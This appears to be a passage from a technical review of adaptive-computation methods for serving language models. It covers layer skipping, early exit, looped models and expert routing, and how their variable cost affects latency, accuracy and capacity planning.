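Letting each token follow its own path prevents forced exits but makes efficient execution harder. Serving systems such as SGLang record the GPU operations for a given batch size once and replay them at every step, assuming that all tokens take the same path. In vSkipper, Da and colleagues adapt this recording method to layer skipping. At each layer with a router, the system sorts the batch's tokens into two groups. It runs the full layer on one group and sends the other through FlexiDepth's alternative path, which requires less computation, then returns all the vectors to their original positions. The recorded operations always have room for the full batch, and the unused parts stop immediately.

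The grouping takes time too. When reading weights dominates decoding, a skipped layer saves only the reading of that request's own cached tokens. The time saved per step is

s × L_r × b × V / BW

where s is the share of routing decisions that skip, L_r the number of layers with routers, b the cache size per token and layer, V the number of cached tokens in the whole batch, and BW the memory bandwidth. For FlexiDepth on an A100 GPU, s is about 0.5, L_r is 16, b is 4 kilobytes and BW is 1.94 terabytes per second. Routing adds a fixed 2.67 milliseconds per step, so it pays off only above about 158,000 cached tokens, for example 158 requests with 1,000 tokens each. Below that, vSkipper decodes with the ordinary full-depth model. It decides separately whether to skip layers in prefill.

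Da and colleagues compared vSkipper with the original model running on standard SGLang. They measured mean latency, the time from sending a request to receiving the complete answer. At 95% of the request rate where the standard system's output stopped growing, vSkipper reduced mean latency by 36.8% on GSM8K, from 26.9 to 17.0 seconds, and by 13.6% on BBH. At 75% of that rate, the reductions were only 6.6% on GSM8K and 4.6% on BBH.

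The GSM8K gain came almost entirely from prefill. Skipping layers only in prefill reduced latency by 35.6%. GSM8K prompts are long and the answers are short, and less arithmetic does mean less time in prefill, as TokenGate's speedups also showed. BBH prompts share examples, so the system already had 91% of the prompt tokens in its cache, and the gain came from decoding.

Queueing made the latency gains larger. When a server is near its limit, each request that finishes sooner also shortens the wait for those behind it, and on GSM8K the time to first token fell by 66%. When there were more requests than the server could handle, vSkipper completed 11.3% more requests per second on GSM8K and 7.4% more on BBH. These throughput gains reflect the processing time saved better than the 36.8% does, because that figure applies to a server near its limit.

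The faster answers were also less accurate. Near capacity, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 74.0% on GSM8K and from 67.9% to 59.5% on BBH. The loss comes from FlexiDepth, since vSkipper added no measurable loss. Other requests don't force a token to skip a layer, but vSkipper switches between full-depth decoding and skipping as the total load changes, so accuracy depends on traffic. At the lower request rate, vSkipper decoded the GSM8K answers at full depth and reached 77.3%. When the server gets busier, a request can change from full depth to skipping partway through its answer.

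### Delaying the deep layers

DREX, the serving system by Liu and colleagues, aims to reduce the time spent reading weights. When a token doesn't meet the exit rule, it waits at the exit layer and its request pauses, while the other requests keep generating tokens with the early layers. Every k steps, the system runs all the waiting tokens through the later layers together, so it reads those weights once for tokens from several steps.

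Let r again be the exit's depth as a fraction of the model. A cycle of k steps reads the early layers k times and the later ones once, which takes the time of 1 + (k − 1)r full passes. A request can take part in the i-th step only if its tokens exited in all the steps before, which has probability p^(i−1). Adding these probabilities gives the average number of tokens per request, so the speedup is

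S = (1 − p^k) / (1 − p) × 1 / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With p = 0.9, r = 0.25 and k = 7, each cycle takes as long as 2.5 full passes and produces about 5.2 tokens per request on average. The speedup is 2.09, compared with an ideal of 3.1 for one request running alone. Longer cycles leave too many requests waiting, and shorter ones require reading the later layers more often than necessary.

DREX can also let a waiting request continue from a guess. As in LayerSkip's self-speculative decoding, the guess is the exit layer's top prediction, and the later layers check it. But DREX trusts tokens that met the exit rule and never checks them. If a share a of the guesses is right, the formula still holds with p replaced by

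p + (1 − p)a

For p = 0.9 and a = 0.4, this is 0.94, and the best speedup rises to 2.37. Liu and colleagues measured 2.22 to 2.24 times the ordinary decoding speed on Llama 2 70B with these exit and guess rates.

These exits were synthetic. A fixed random rule determined which tokens exited and which guesses counted as correct, so the experiment measures the serving system but not answer quality. With real exits in LayerSkip models, DREX decoded news summaries 1.58 to 1.91 times as fast as the full-depth models when memory was full, and stayed within 1.4 ROUGE-2 points of their scores. The gains were smaller when the models continued passages from books. On math problems, early exit alone reduced the LayerSkip models' accuracy by up to 33 points, and no serving system can recover that loss.

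On BBH, DREX had no forced exits and scored 44.0%, close to the 43.0% scored when requests were processed one at a time. Its answers still vary slightly with the batch because batch size affects rounding. For one set of documents, 68 to 70% of DREX's outputs were identical in batches of 1 and 64, compared with 84 to 88% for the full-depth model. With software that keeps rounding independent of batch size, all 20,055 exit decisions compared were the same.

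On Llama 2 70B, DREX with guessing reduced the average time between tokens, but its longest pauses were typically 2.6 times as long as the full-depth model's, which users may notice. An operator can limit the pauses, but a limit of one and a half times the full-depth model's average time per token reduced the speedup from about 2.2 to about 1.5.

Speculative decoding avoids early exit's loss of quality. Liu and colleagues compared DREX with EAGLE, a speculative method that drafts tokens with a small added component. On news summaries, EAGLE was faster in batches of 16, while DREX was faster when memory was full. On continuing book passages, EAGLE was 7 to 36% faster than DREX on the two Llama 2 models, so early exit was both slower and lower in quality there.

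### Why vSkipper gains more in some settings

Liu and colleagues also rebuilt vSkipper's way of grouping tokens inside their own system. On Llama 2 70B it raised decoding speed by at most 7.0%, which seems to conflict with vSkipper's results. The difference depends on what takes up the time in each step. The following speedups are for the same synthetic exits, with 90% of tokens exiting after a quarter of the layers. The DREX figures assume that 40% of guesses are right:

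| Model | Requests when memory is full | Grouping, 16 requests | Grouping, memory full | DREX, memory full |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 70B | 47 | 1.01× | 1.07× | 2.24× |
| Llama 2 70B on two GPUs | 280 | 0.98× | 1.63× | 2.35× |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 1.18× | 1.72× | 2.38× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 527 | 0.93× | 1.94× | 1.97× |

The 70B model's weights fill most of a single GPU, leaving room for only 47 requests, and reading the weights takes most of each step, which grouping does not avoid. In the 13B model with full memory, the caches are 5.7 times as large as the weights, so skipping a token's attention in the later layers avoids a lot of reading. With 527 requests in the 8B model, arithmetic limits the speed, and each skipped layer saves time directly. DREX then has almost no advantage. With few requests, grouping is slower than the ordinary model.

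Da and colleagues used an 8B model with about 411,000 cached tokens near capacity, well above their break-even point. They also measured prefill and queueing time, whereas Liu and colleagues measured only decoding. FlexiDepth skips about a quarter of all layers, while the synthetic exits skip about two thirds. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but their percentages can't be compared directly.

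### Refilling the batch in looped models

Looped models make batching easier because a token on its second pass and another on its fifth use the same weights. Schwethelm and colleagues use this to keep the batch large. When a token leaves the loop, another takes its place before the next pass. In their illustration, three requests sharing two places in the batch finish in six passes with refilling and eight without it.

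The exit check comes at the end of a pass, so the GPU would sit idle while the CPU prepared the next batch. To avoid this, the system makes each exit decision one pass ahead, which didn't reduce accuracy in the researchers' tests. With refilling, Ouro 1.4B, which has almost no computation outside its loop, achieved up to 99% of the speedup they estimated was possible. Huginn 3.5B has ordinary layers before and after its loop, and running these for a few tokens at a time takes so long that the system did better without refilling. Without it, Huginn achieved 83 to 96% of the estimated possible speedup.

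These percentages say how well the system uses the available savings, which may themselves be small. If F_0 is the computation outside the loop, F_r the computation of one pass, and d the average number of passes, the speedup in decoding is at most

(F_0 + r_max F_r) / (F_0 + d F_r)

where r_max is the fixed number of passes without early exit. Prefill reduces the overall gain further. If it takes 30% of the total time and decoding becomes twice as fast, the complete response is only 1 / (0.3 + 0.7/2), or 1.54, times as fast.

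### When the answer gets longer

All these speedups depend on the adaptive model writing no more than the full-depth model. If a method reduces the computation per token by 25%, an answer that is a third longer cancels the saving, ignoring the computation for the prompt. Damaged models can write much longer answers because they sometimes repeat the same text until they reach a length limit.

*SafeDepth* reports the computation for complete responses on GSM8K, including the prompt, with answers limited to 512 tokens. DiffSkip, one of the methods in the comparison, lets tokens skip the MLPs but keeps attention. Work is in trillions of operations for the matrix multiplications:

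| Version of Llama-3-8B | Accuracy | Outputs that loop | Average output tokens | Work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full-depth model | 70.4% | 0.1% | 167 | 3.70 |
| FlexiDepth | 65.7% | 2.7% | 188 | 3.19 |
| DiffSkip | 63.3% | 94.9% | 512 | 6.78 |
| SafeDepth | 66.6% | 1.1% | 145 | 2.60 |

DiffSkip used 83% more computation than the full-depth model, even though it skips part of the work for each token. Its accuracy barely reflects the extra computation, because in most cases the model probably reached its answer before it began to loop. SafeDepth used 30% less computation than the full-depth model, partly because its answers were 13% shorter. Non-adaptive methods can also loop. ShortGPT, which permanently removes 8 of the 32 layers, looped in 97% of its outputs and used 6.84 trillion operations.

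The output limit affects how much loops appear to slow generation. In this test, a loop can add at most a few hundred tokens, but without a short limit it may continue for thousands. Da and colleagues ran FlexiDepth on vSkipper and let it generate until it stopped on its own or filled its context, at roughly 6,000 to 8,000 tokens. Near capacity on GSM8K, it wrote an average of 330 tokens, compared with 116 for the original model on standard SGLang. Most of the increase came from the 99 of 3,600 requests that ran until the context was full, compared with 3 for the original model. Mean latency rose from 22.4 to 38.2 seconds instead of falling by 36.8%, and on BBH it rose from 21.9 to 31.9 seconds.

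Each of these figures comes from one run, and the model always chose the most probable token. Repetition penalties are a common remedy for loops, but Da and colleagues did not test whether they would restore the speedup.

Answers can also get longer without looping. *SafeDepth* reports that FlexiDepth used 7.07 trillion operations per response on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests, while the full-depth model used 3.97 trillion. FlexiDepth looped in only 4% of cases, but its responses were almost three times as long. The full-depth model gave fewer harmful answers, and refusals are usually short, so it probably used fewer operations partly because it refused more often.

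In one of Da and colleagues' tests, the adaptive model, FlexiDepth, generated less text than the original model. The test used CoQA, which asks questions about a passage. Only 2% of the original model's outputs ran past 4,096 tokens, but they made up 94% of all the text it generated. Near capacity, FlexiDepth ran out of context on 59 of 4,000 requests, compared with 81 for the original model, and mean latency fell from 11.9 to 8.8 seconds.

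## How much room for early exit is left in recent models?

Most of the early-exit speedups so far came from older models, such as T5 and Llama 2, or from models with special training. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether predictions in newer models still stop changing before the last layer. They found that the room for early exit has tended to shrink since Llama 2, and that several recent models have almost none. They attribute this to better training and new designs that leave fewer layers redundant.

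### The early-exit adaptability score

For an exit after layer l of L, the score combines the share of layers skipped with the similarity between the exit and the last layer. The share skipped is

w_l = (L − l) / L

For the similarity, Wei and colleagues apply the model's own output head after layer l. They compute the cosine similarity between the resulting scores for all vocabulary tokens and the final ones, and rescale it to a value s_l between 0 and 1. The score for that layer is

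A_l = s_l^α × w_l^(1−α)

where α sets how much similarity counts relative to skipping. Averaging A_l over all layers except the last gives the model's early-exit adaptability score.

Multiplying the two terms is meant to penalize exits that are early but inaccurate, or accurate but late, but the penalty can be weak. Suppose α is 0.5 and a cosine of 0 becomes 0.5 after rescaling. In a 32-layer model, an exit after layer 16 with a cosine of 0.6 then scores 0.63. An exit after layer 8 with a cosine of 0, whose scores are unrelated to the final ones, still gets 0.61. A model with a cosine of 0 at every layer would average 0.47, and one with perfect agreement from the first layer 0.67.

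The published scores range from 0.35 to 0.59, and the decline is uneven. Llama 2 7B scores 0.52, Llama 3 8B 0.46 and Llama 4 Scout 0.47. But scores for Alibaba's Qwen models rose with each generation, from 0.36 for Qwen2-7B to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 for Qwen3-8B. gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, has the highest score.

### An exit rule that knows the final scores

To estimate the possible savings, Wei and colleagues used an oracle, an exit rule with information that no real rule could have. For each token, the system runs all the layers and compares every layer's vocabulary scores with the final ones. It then outputs the top token from the first layer whose similarity reaches a threshold. The researchers searched for the threshold that skipped the most layers while costing at most five points of accuracy. They used the same 100 prompts per dataset for every model:

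| Model | Adaptability score | MMLU accuracy, full depth and oracle | Layers skipped | GSM8K accuracy, full depth and oracle | Layers skipped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 41%, 38% | 4.69% | 21%, 17% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 54%, 52% | 0.18% | 37%, 33% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.47 | 76%, 73% | 0.32% | 85%, 82% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 | 24%, 24% | 0.00% | 53%, 53% | 0.00% |
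| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 41%, 39% | 0.10% | 54%, 51% | 0.62% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.59 | 74%, 69% | 7.26% | 61%, 57% | 4.48% |

On MMLU, the oracle saved about one and a half of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers per token. In Llama 3 8B, it saved one layer for every 17 tokens, which is far less computation than a real exit rule would use on its checks.

The individual figures have more decimal places than 100 prompts can support. The five-point limit amounts to five questions, so a few answers can decide which threshold is acceptable. Qwen2-7B's 24% on MMLU is no better than guessing among four options, so we can learn little about early exit from that result. The adaptability score is also a poor guide to how many layers can be skipped. Qwen3-8B scores almost as high as Llama 2 7B, but on MMLU the share of layers the oracle skipped was 47 times as large for Llama 2 7B.

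The oracle's savings, which Wei and colleagues call an upper bound, limit only exit rules based on this kind of similarity. Cosine similarity compares scores across the whole vocabulary, but greedy decoding uses only the top token, so two layers can score thousands of unlikely tokens differently and still produce the same word. An oracle that exits at the first layer whose top token matches the final layer's would reproduce the full-depth text exactly, as long as the cache stays complete. The 3.3-fold speedup estimated in *River-LLM* for Llama 3.2 1B uses this criterion, but with trained exit layers. It shows that a recent model can have considerable room for early exit when something other than the original output head decodes the intermediate layers.

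### Size, architecture and training

Within the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Llama 4 families, larger models usually had higher adaptability scores. Wei and colleagues conclude that early exit remains promising for dense models (those without separate experts) with more than 20 billion weights, but they report no oracle results for dense models of that size. Llama 4 Scout, the largest model in the oracle test, skipped almost nothing. It has 109 billion weights and uses 17 billion of them per token.

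*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) gives reason to doubt the effect of size. It measures how many layers a token must pass through before the five most probable candidates for the next token overlap by more than 30% with the final five. On GSM8K, this took 86% of the layers in the Qwen2.5 version with 1.5 billion weights and 95 to 96% in the instruction-tuned versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The larger models' predictions therefore settled slightly later relative to their depth. Versions trained to write long reasoning before answering showed no consistent change.

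Wei and colleagues compared one model of each architecture. Similarity rose earliest in the dense Qwen3-8B, later in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and latest in Mamba-Codestral-7B, a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text instead of attending to earlier tokens. They suggest that mixture-of-experts models make the final prediction in deeper layers. But gpt-oss-20b, also a mixture-of-experts model, had the most room for early exit of all. Its vocabulary scores were close to the final ones from early on, although the order of the top candidates kept changing.

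Experiments that remove experts also show no common pattern across mixture-of-experts models. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports that in *OLMoE*, a 16-layer model, removing seven of a token's eight experts in a single tested layer up to layer 9 raised the prediction error by less than 0.083 on average. Removing two in the last layer raised it by 0.155. In a Qwen model, sensitivity was not concentrated at the end. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) found the opposite of OLMoE's pattern in a 40-layer model, whose last ten layers tolerated the removal of experts best.

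The evidence on training fits the decline better. In early training checkpoints of Pythia-12B, similarity to the final scores rose almost in a straight line from layer to layer. By the end of training, it stayed low through the middle layers and rose mainly near the last layer. Instruction tuning had a similar effect on Qwen3-4B, whose scores approached the final ones at later layers after tuning. Each comparison involves only one model, but recent models generally receive more of both kinds of training. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, up from 2 trillion for Llama 2.

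### Reading the middle layers with a trained head

Low similarity can mean that the model hasn't yet computed its next-token prediction by a middle layer, or that the layer encodes the prediction in a form the final output head can't decode. Training a separate head for the layer helps distinguish the two.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, did this with Mistral 7B, using only about 8,000 training tokens. At block 15, about halfway through the model, the original head agreed with the full-depth model's top token 5.5% of the time and the trained head 30.2%. At block 27, the trained head raised agreement from 33.7% to 49.4%. Longer training, on 866,000 tokens, gave 35 to 53% agreement across three models. Testing only the original head therefore underestimates how much information about the final prediction the middle layers contain.

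The trained heads still did not make good exits, and they often assigned high confidence to the wrong token. A confidence threshold of 0.95 saved 6.4% of the computation but raised perplexity from 11.3 to 15.6. A threshold of 0.5 saved 26.9% but raised perplexity to 47.1.

Common words may be part of the difficulty. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied trained heads to four models. When Llama 3 8B's final prediction was a word such as "the", that word first ranked top around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs did so nearer layer 20. But early layers predict common words by default. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the first layer's top predictions, compared with about a third of the final ones, and later layers replaced almost 80% of these early guesses. An exit rule therefore has to distinguish correct early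 predictions of common words from the many that later layers will replace.

Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, obtained much higher exit rates by counting more early tokens as acceptable. Kaplan left the models unchanged and trained one matrix to translate a middle layer's vector into the form the output head takes as input. An early token was acceptable if it belonged to the smallest set of candidates that together held 90% of the full-depth model's probability. For each kind of text, Kaplan chose the lowest threshold at which 90% of the early tokens were acceptable. Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, 96% of tokens could exit on arithmetic problems, 22% in English explanations and 8% in Chinese ones.

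Not all of these rates save computation. The output head costs about as much as five of this model's 28 layers. An early exit therefore costs 14 layers plus one use of the head, or 19 layers' worth, compared with 33 for a normal pass. A token that fails the test costs 38, because the system uses the head twice. If a share e of tokens exits, the average cost is

38 − 19e

This falls below 33 only when more than 26% of tokens exit. By this estimate, early exit would cut the computation for arithmetic by 40% but increase it for both kinds of explanation.

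Three models each solved all 60 arithmetic test problems at full depth but only 10 to 28 with early exit, even though arithmetic seemed to have the most room for it. This exposes a weakness in the measure. If 90% of early-exit tokens are acceptable, a solution with 50 of them still contains about five that are not, and a single wrong digit can make the answer wrong.

Training the model itself for early exit makes a larger difference. On Wei and colleagues' measure, the LayerSkip version of Llama 3 8B scores 0.54, compared with 0.46 for the original. A 7-billion-weight model from EE-LLM, a system that builds exits into training, scores 0.56. Both score higher than Llama 2 7B. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that such training can improve early exit, and they limit their conclusions to methods that need little or none of it. They did not run the oracle on these two models. LayerSkip's training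 also lowered the model's full-depth accuracy.

### Are the later layers redundant?

The case for early exit often rests on evidence that later layers do little. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined this in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten GSM8K problems, by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how the outputs of the layers above it changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model affected the layers above it much less than skipping one in the first half did, but it changed the prediction for the current token just as much.

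They then skipped a layer only for the tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half now had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token and computes little that later tokens reuse. They consider this an inefficient use of depth, but it doesn't make those layers safe to skip in decoding, where the model needs a prediction from every token it generates. Prefill should offer more room for skipping because only the last prompt token needs a prediction, and the Probe and Skip experiment also suggests this.

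Layers can also be similar without being unnecessary. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) suggest that most middle layers perform much the same task with different errors, which partly cancel out when the model adds up their outputs. Using about 200 data points from models of different sizes, they estimated that the prediction error due to limited depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Going from 32 layers to 31 would raise this error by about 3%, while halving the depth would double it. The estimate comes from separately trained models, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of an early exit. But it explains how a model can tolerate losing any one of many layers and still need most of them.

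In the same study, 99.6% of the tokens in Pythia-410m kept changing by similar small amounts throughout the middle layers. The few that stopped changing early were mostly the first tokens of documents. This may explain a result in *TIDE* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026), which trained routers to detect when a token's vector is close to its final state. It reports that all 322 prompt tokens in an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model exited early, but 306 of them exited at layer 31, the last of 32 when counting from 0. The other 16 exited at layer 11. The test had 16 prompts, so these may have been the first token of each prompt. The system also runs every layer before it chooses an exit, so even the exits at layer 11 skip no layers.

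Permanently deleting layers is another way to test for redundancy. According to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), models that lose 20 to 25% of their layers keep more than 80% of their accuracy on classification tests, but not reliably on tasks that require written solutions, such as GSM8K. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing even very few layers can ruin long reasoning, partly by causing repetitive loops, while scores on knowledge tests stay stable. Multiple-choice results can therefore make recent reasoning models look more redundant than they are in use.

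A model can sometimes spare layers that aren't at the end. *KnapSpec* (2026) chooses attention and MLP sublayers to skip when drafting tokens for the full model to check. In Llama-3.1-8B, it almost never skipped the middle sublayers from the MLP of layer 14 to the attention of layer 17, but it often skipped the attention of layer 24. Layer skipping can leave out a sublayer like this and still run later ones, which early exit can't do.

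## Do harder inputs get more computation, and how much does the cost vary?

The usual argument for adaptive computation is that easy tokens need less computation than hard ones, but a token can be hard in different ways. The model may give a low probability to the token that actually comes next, which means a high loss (the negative logarithm of that probability). The task may take many steps to solve. The model's top candidate may also keep changing until one of the last layers.

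These measures often disagree. After "My cat is called", the next word has a high loss, but more layers won't help the model predict the name. The last digit of a long sum takes many steps to compute, but can have a low loss once the model has computed it. In LayerSkip's coding example, the word "for" looked easy, but the prediction settled only in a late layer. During generation, an exit rule can measure only how confident or stable the prediction looks, not its loss or the number of steps the task requires.

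### Tasks with a known number of steps

*Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) used artificial tasks with adjustable difficulty. One was arithmetic modulo 23 with 3 to 16 operations. Another gave the model a network of 3 to 30 items and asked for everything a given item depends on. A third group covered 23 standard problems, such as sorting lists of different lengths.

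They trained small looped transformers that could repeat a shared block up to 14 times for the arithmetic and 6 times for the other tasks. One version chose each token's number of passes before the first pass, and the other decided after every pass whether to stop. Training added this penalty to the prediction error:

γ × average over tokens of KL(q_i ‖ p)

Here q_i is the model's probability distribution over the possible numbers of passes for token i, p is a fixed distribution that usually favors fewer passes, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The training data did not label problems as easy or hard.

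Both versions still learned to use more passes on harder problems. In the arithmetic and network tasks, they used nearly all the available passes at first, then cut back once they had learned the task. But the versions responded to different signs of difficulty. In the network task, the version that chose in advance mainly gave more passes to items with many connections, while the other allocated passes according to the progress of the search, such as its depth.

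The models still used more passes on larger inputs, but their accuracy on the standard problems fell sharply at input sizes missing from the training data, even sizes between those they had seen.

The link to difficulty disappeared in ordinary language. Moosa and colleagues added the same mechanisms to a looped Llama model and tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school math questions that become harder as they gain extra clauses:

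| Questions | Accuracy, always 8 passes | Accuracy and passes, chosen in advance | Accuracy and passes, decided after each pass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 46.3% | 45.7%, 6.06 | 43.7%, 4.11 |
| One extra clause | 23.5% | 24.1%, 6.00 | 23.0%, 4.11 |
| Two extra clauses | 5.8% | 5.8%, 5.98 | 5.1%, 4.00 |

The models saved a quarter to a half of the passes with little loss of accuracy, but they used no more passes per token on the hardest questions than on the easiest. Saving passes is therefore no evidence that a model uses more computation on harder inputs.

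The penalty may be partly responsible. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) argues that applying such a penalty to each token separately pushes all tokens toward the same spread of depths. It proposes penalizing only the average over a training batch, so that individual tokens can differ. Moosa and colleagues applied the penalty to each token separately, but depth still followed difficulty in their artificial tasks.

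Evidence that ordinary transformers use more layers on harder inputs is also mixed. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested them on chains of relations of different lengths, with one-token answers. Models fine-tuned with few constraints reached plausible answers at earlier layers when the task was easier. Models fine-tuned to keep their general language ability did not, so early exit would save no more computation on easy tasks than on hard ones in those models.

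### When predictions settle

Logan measured in July 2026 how long each token's prediction keeps changing in the small looped model described earlier. A token counts as still changing if the divergence between its last two predicted distributions is above 0.001:

| Pass | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tokens still changing | 99.8% | 96.3% | 72.7% | 33.0% | 10.0% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

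Logan writes that the median token has settled by about pass six, but in these figures it settles at pass seven. Tokens settle at different passes, but most settle close together. The share still changing drops by 63 percentage points between passes six and eight.

The number of passes varies slightly with the kind of token. With the exit rule, the model used an average of 3.58 passes on spaces, 3.81 on numerals, 4.16 on punctuation and 4.25 on words. In an even smaller model trained on children's stories, numerals took the most passes. Logan's explanation is that the stories contain simple arithmetic, while numbers on the web are often isolated facts that the model can't work out. So a prediction can settle early either because the model has found the answer or because it has no way to find it.

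Choosing which tokens get extra passes lowered cross-entropy only slightly here, and running fewer passes for every token would have achieved most of the saving in computation. At an average of three passes, the exit rule had a cross-entropy of 3.231, compared with 3.272 when every token got three. At five passes the figures were 3.192 and 3.199, and eight passes for every token gave 3.189.

Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, also found little to gain from varying the number of passes. A model they trained to run exactly three passes was only about 0.02 bits per byte worse at predicting text than one trained to run eight. An exit rule that averages three passes is unlikely to beat the three-pass model by more than that.

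Adaptive depth may help more with written solutions to math problems than with web text. Schwethelm and colleagues found that it gave higher accuracy on GSM8K than a fixed number of passes at every average depth. Average loss on web text counts all tokens equally, so it may understate the value of extra passes for the few tokens that a solution depends on.

### Loss and the number of experts

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation*, compared computation with loss directly. They trained mixture-of-experts models in which the number of experts can vary between tokens. Under expert choice, each expert processes the k tokens in a batch that score highest for it, so one token may get several experts and another none. Under expert threshold routing, expert i processes every token whose score exceeds a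 cutoff c_i. After each training batch, the cutoff moves slightly:

new c_i = 0.999 c_i + 0.001 × (k-th highest score in the batch)

Expert choice fixes the computation budget for each batch. Threshold routing keeps to its budget only on average, with each expert processing about its intended share of tokens over many batches.

With expert choice over batches of about 2,000 tokens, tokens with a higher loss got more experts. The relation was flatter with threshold routing, where tokens with a medium loss got the most experts and those with the highest loss got fewer. Yet threshold routing produced the better model, with a cross-entropy of 2.844, compared with 2.910 for expert choice and 2.893 for a model that gave every token the same number of experts.

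Batch size explains much of the difference between the two schemes, since expert choice over 512,000 tokens reached 2.843. The comparison shows that a model can predict well without allocating computation according to loss, but because of the batch-size effect, it can't show that allocating it that way is harmful. Giving less computation to the worst-predicted tokens may even be sensible if many of them are like the cat's name.

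*AdaPonderLM* (2026) found an uneven relation between a token's loss and the number of steps it received in a looped model that learns when to stop. Tokens that stopped at the second step had the lowest average loss, about 1.0. Loss was higher for tokens that stopped at the first step or continued past the second.

### Why the average cost misleads

For an operator, the size of the variation matters more than its cause. In the earlier example, where 90% of tokens exit after a quarter of the layers, the ideal speedup is 3.1. If only 50% exit there, the speedup falls to 1.6 and the work per token rises from 32.5% to 62.5% of a full pass. Servers that were 70% busy would then receive 135% of the work they can handle. Exit rates can vary even more across ordinary text, as Kaplan's did between arithmetic and explanations in Chinese.

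A reported average may also understate the computation used. The looped models of Wu and colleagues have a small halting head that gives a probability of stopping after each pass. As in Graves's recurrent networks, computation for a token stops when the sum of these probabilities reaches a limit. With one common training method and a limit of 90%, a model with 370 million weights predicted an average of 3.7 passes but ran an average of 7.8 out of a maximum of eight. If more than 10% of the probability falls on the last pass, the sum can't reach 90% before then.

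A different training method, with a strong push toward early stopping and a limit of 30%, reduced the passes per token to 2.8. But a batch of 32 requests ran 4.4 passes because it had to wait for its slowest token. The model was 0.022 bits per byte better than one without a halting head that ran 2.8 passes, but only 0.001 better than one that ran 4.4, as the batch did. Schwethelm and colleagues avoid this wait by refilling the batch.

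Differences between requests add to the problem. Suppose a service receives 100 requests per second, all of the same length, and one request at full depth takes one unit of work. In 80% of the requests, 90% of tokens exit after a quarter of the layers, so each request takes 0.325 units. In the other 20%, only 10% of tokens exit, and each request takes 0.925. The average is 0.445 units, which is less than half of what a hard request takes. (The example assumes that time is proportional to the layers run, which is generous to early exit in batches.)

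With H hard requests in a second, the total work is

32.5 + 0.6H

If hard requests arrive independently, H is at most 30 in 99% of seconds, so 50.5 units per second are nearly always enough. But hard requests can arrive together, for instance when a class starts the same math assignment. Suppose that 65% of requests are hard during bursts that make up a tenth of the time, and 15% are hard otherwise. The overall share of hard requests is still 20% and average computation is still 44.5 units per second, but the bursts require 71.5 units per second.

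| Basis for planning | Capacity in units per second | Saving compared with full depth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average work | 44.5 | 55% |
| 99th percentile, independent requests | 50.5 | 50% |
| 99th percentile, with bursts | 75.1 | 25% |
| Full-depth model | 100 | – |

A service with a capacity of 50.5 units per second falls behind by 21 units each second during a burst. After a minute, the backlog is 1,260 units. Normal traffic then leaves 9 units per second free, so clearing the backlog takes another 140 seconds. Easy requests that arrive in the meantime also have to wait.

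Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, makes the same argument about models that vary the number of experts. Controlling the average number of experts doesn't guarantee short delays, because difficult tokens can cluster in one batch or period. The survey does not measure how often this happens, so an operator would have to measure it in the service's own traffic. Someone could also cause such a cluster deliberately by sending inputs designed to require more computation.

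### When a threshold meets a new workload

Operators usually choose a threshold on sample text, and the scores may be distributed differently in the text that users send. Chen, Lai and colleagues encountered this problem in *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (September 2026), which compared rules for skipping some of a token's selected experts. The same threshold gave a different average number of experts when models wrote out solutions than when they only scored multiple-choice answers. The researchers therefore set thresholds separately for the two kinds of test and reported the number of experts the model actually used.

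Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CED-MoE*, measured how large the drift can be. Qwen3-30B-A3B normally uses eight experts per token in each layer. They set thresholds on web text for an average of 3.2 and then changed the workload:

| Workload | Threshold on the router's probability | Threshold on a relative score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Other web text | 3.10 | 3.15 |
| Wikipedia | 3.08 | 3.12 |
| GSM8K prompts | 2.26 | 3.10 |
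| GSM8K answers | 1.82 | 3.25 |

With the plain probability threshold, the model used 43% fewer experts than planned while writing math solutions. It used less computation on multi-step arithmetic than on web text, which an operator tracking only total computation would see as an improvement.

The relative score compares each expert's probability p_j with the total for that expert and all those ranked above it:

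s_j = p_j / (p_1 + … + p_j)

The model adds experts in order of rank until a score does not exceed the threshold. The scores stay the same if all the probabilities shrink by the same factor, so the rule is less sensitive to changes in the text. On GSM8K, the rule reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for all eight experts. The plain threshold used fewer experts and scored 2.8 points lower.

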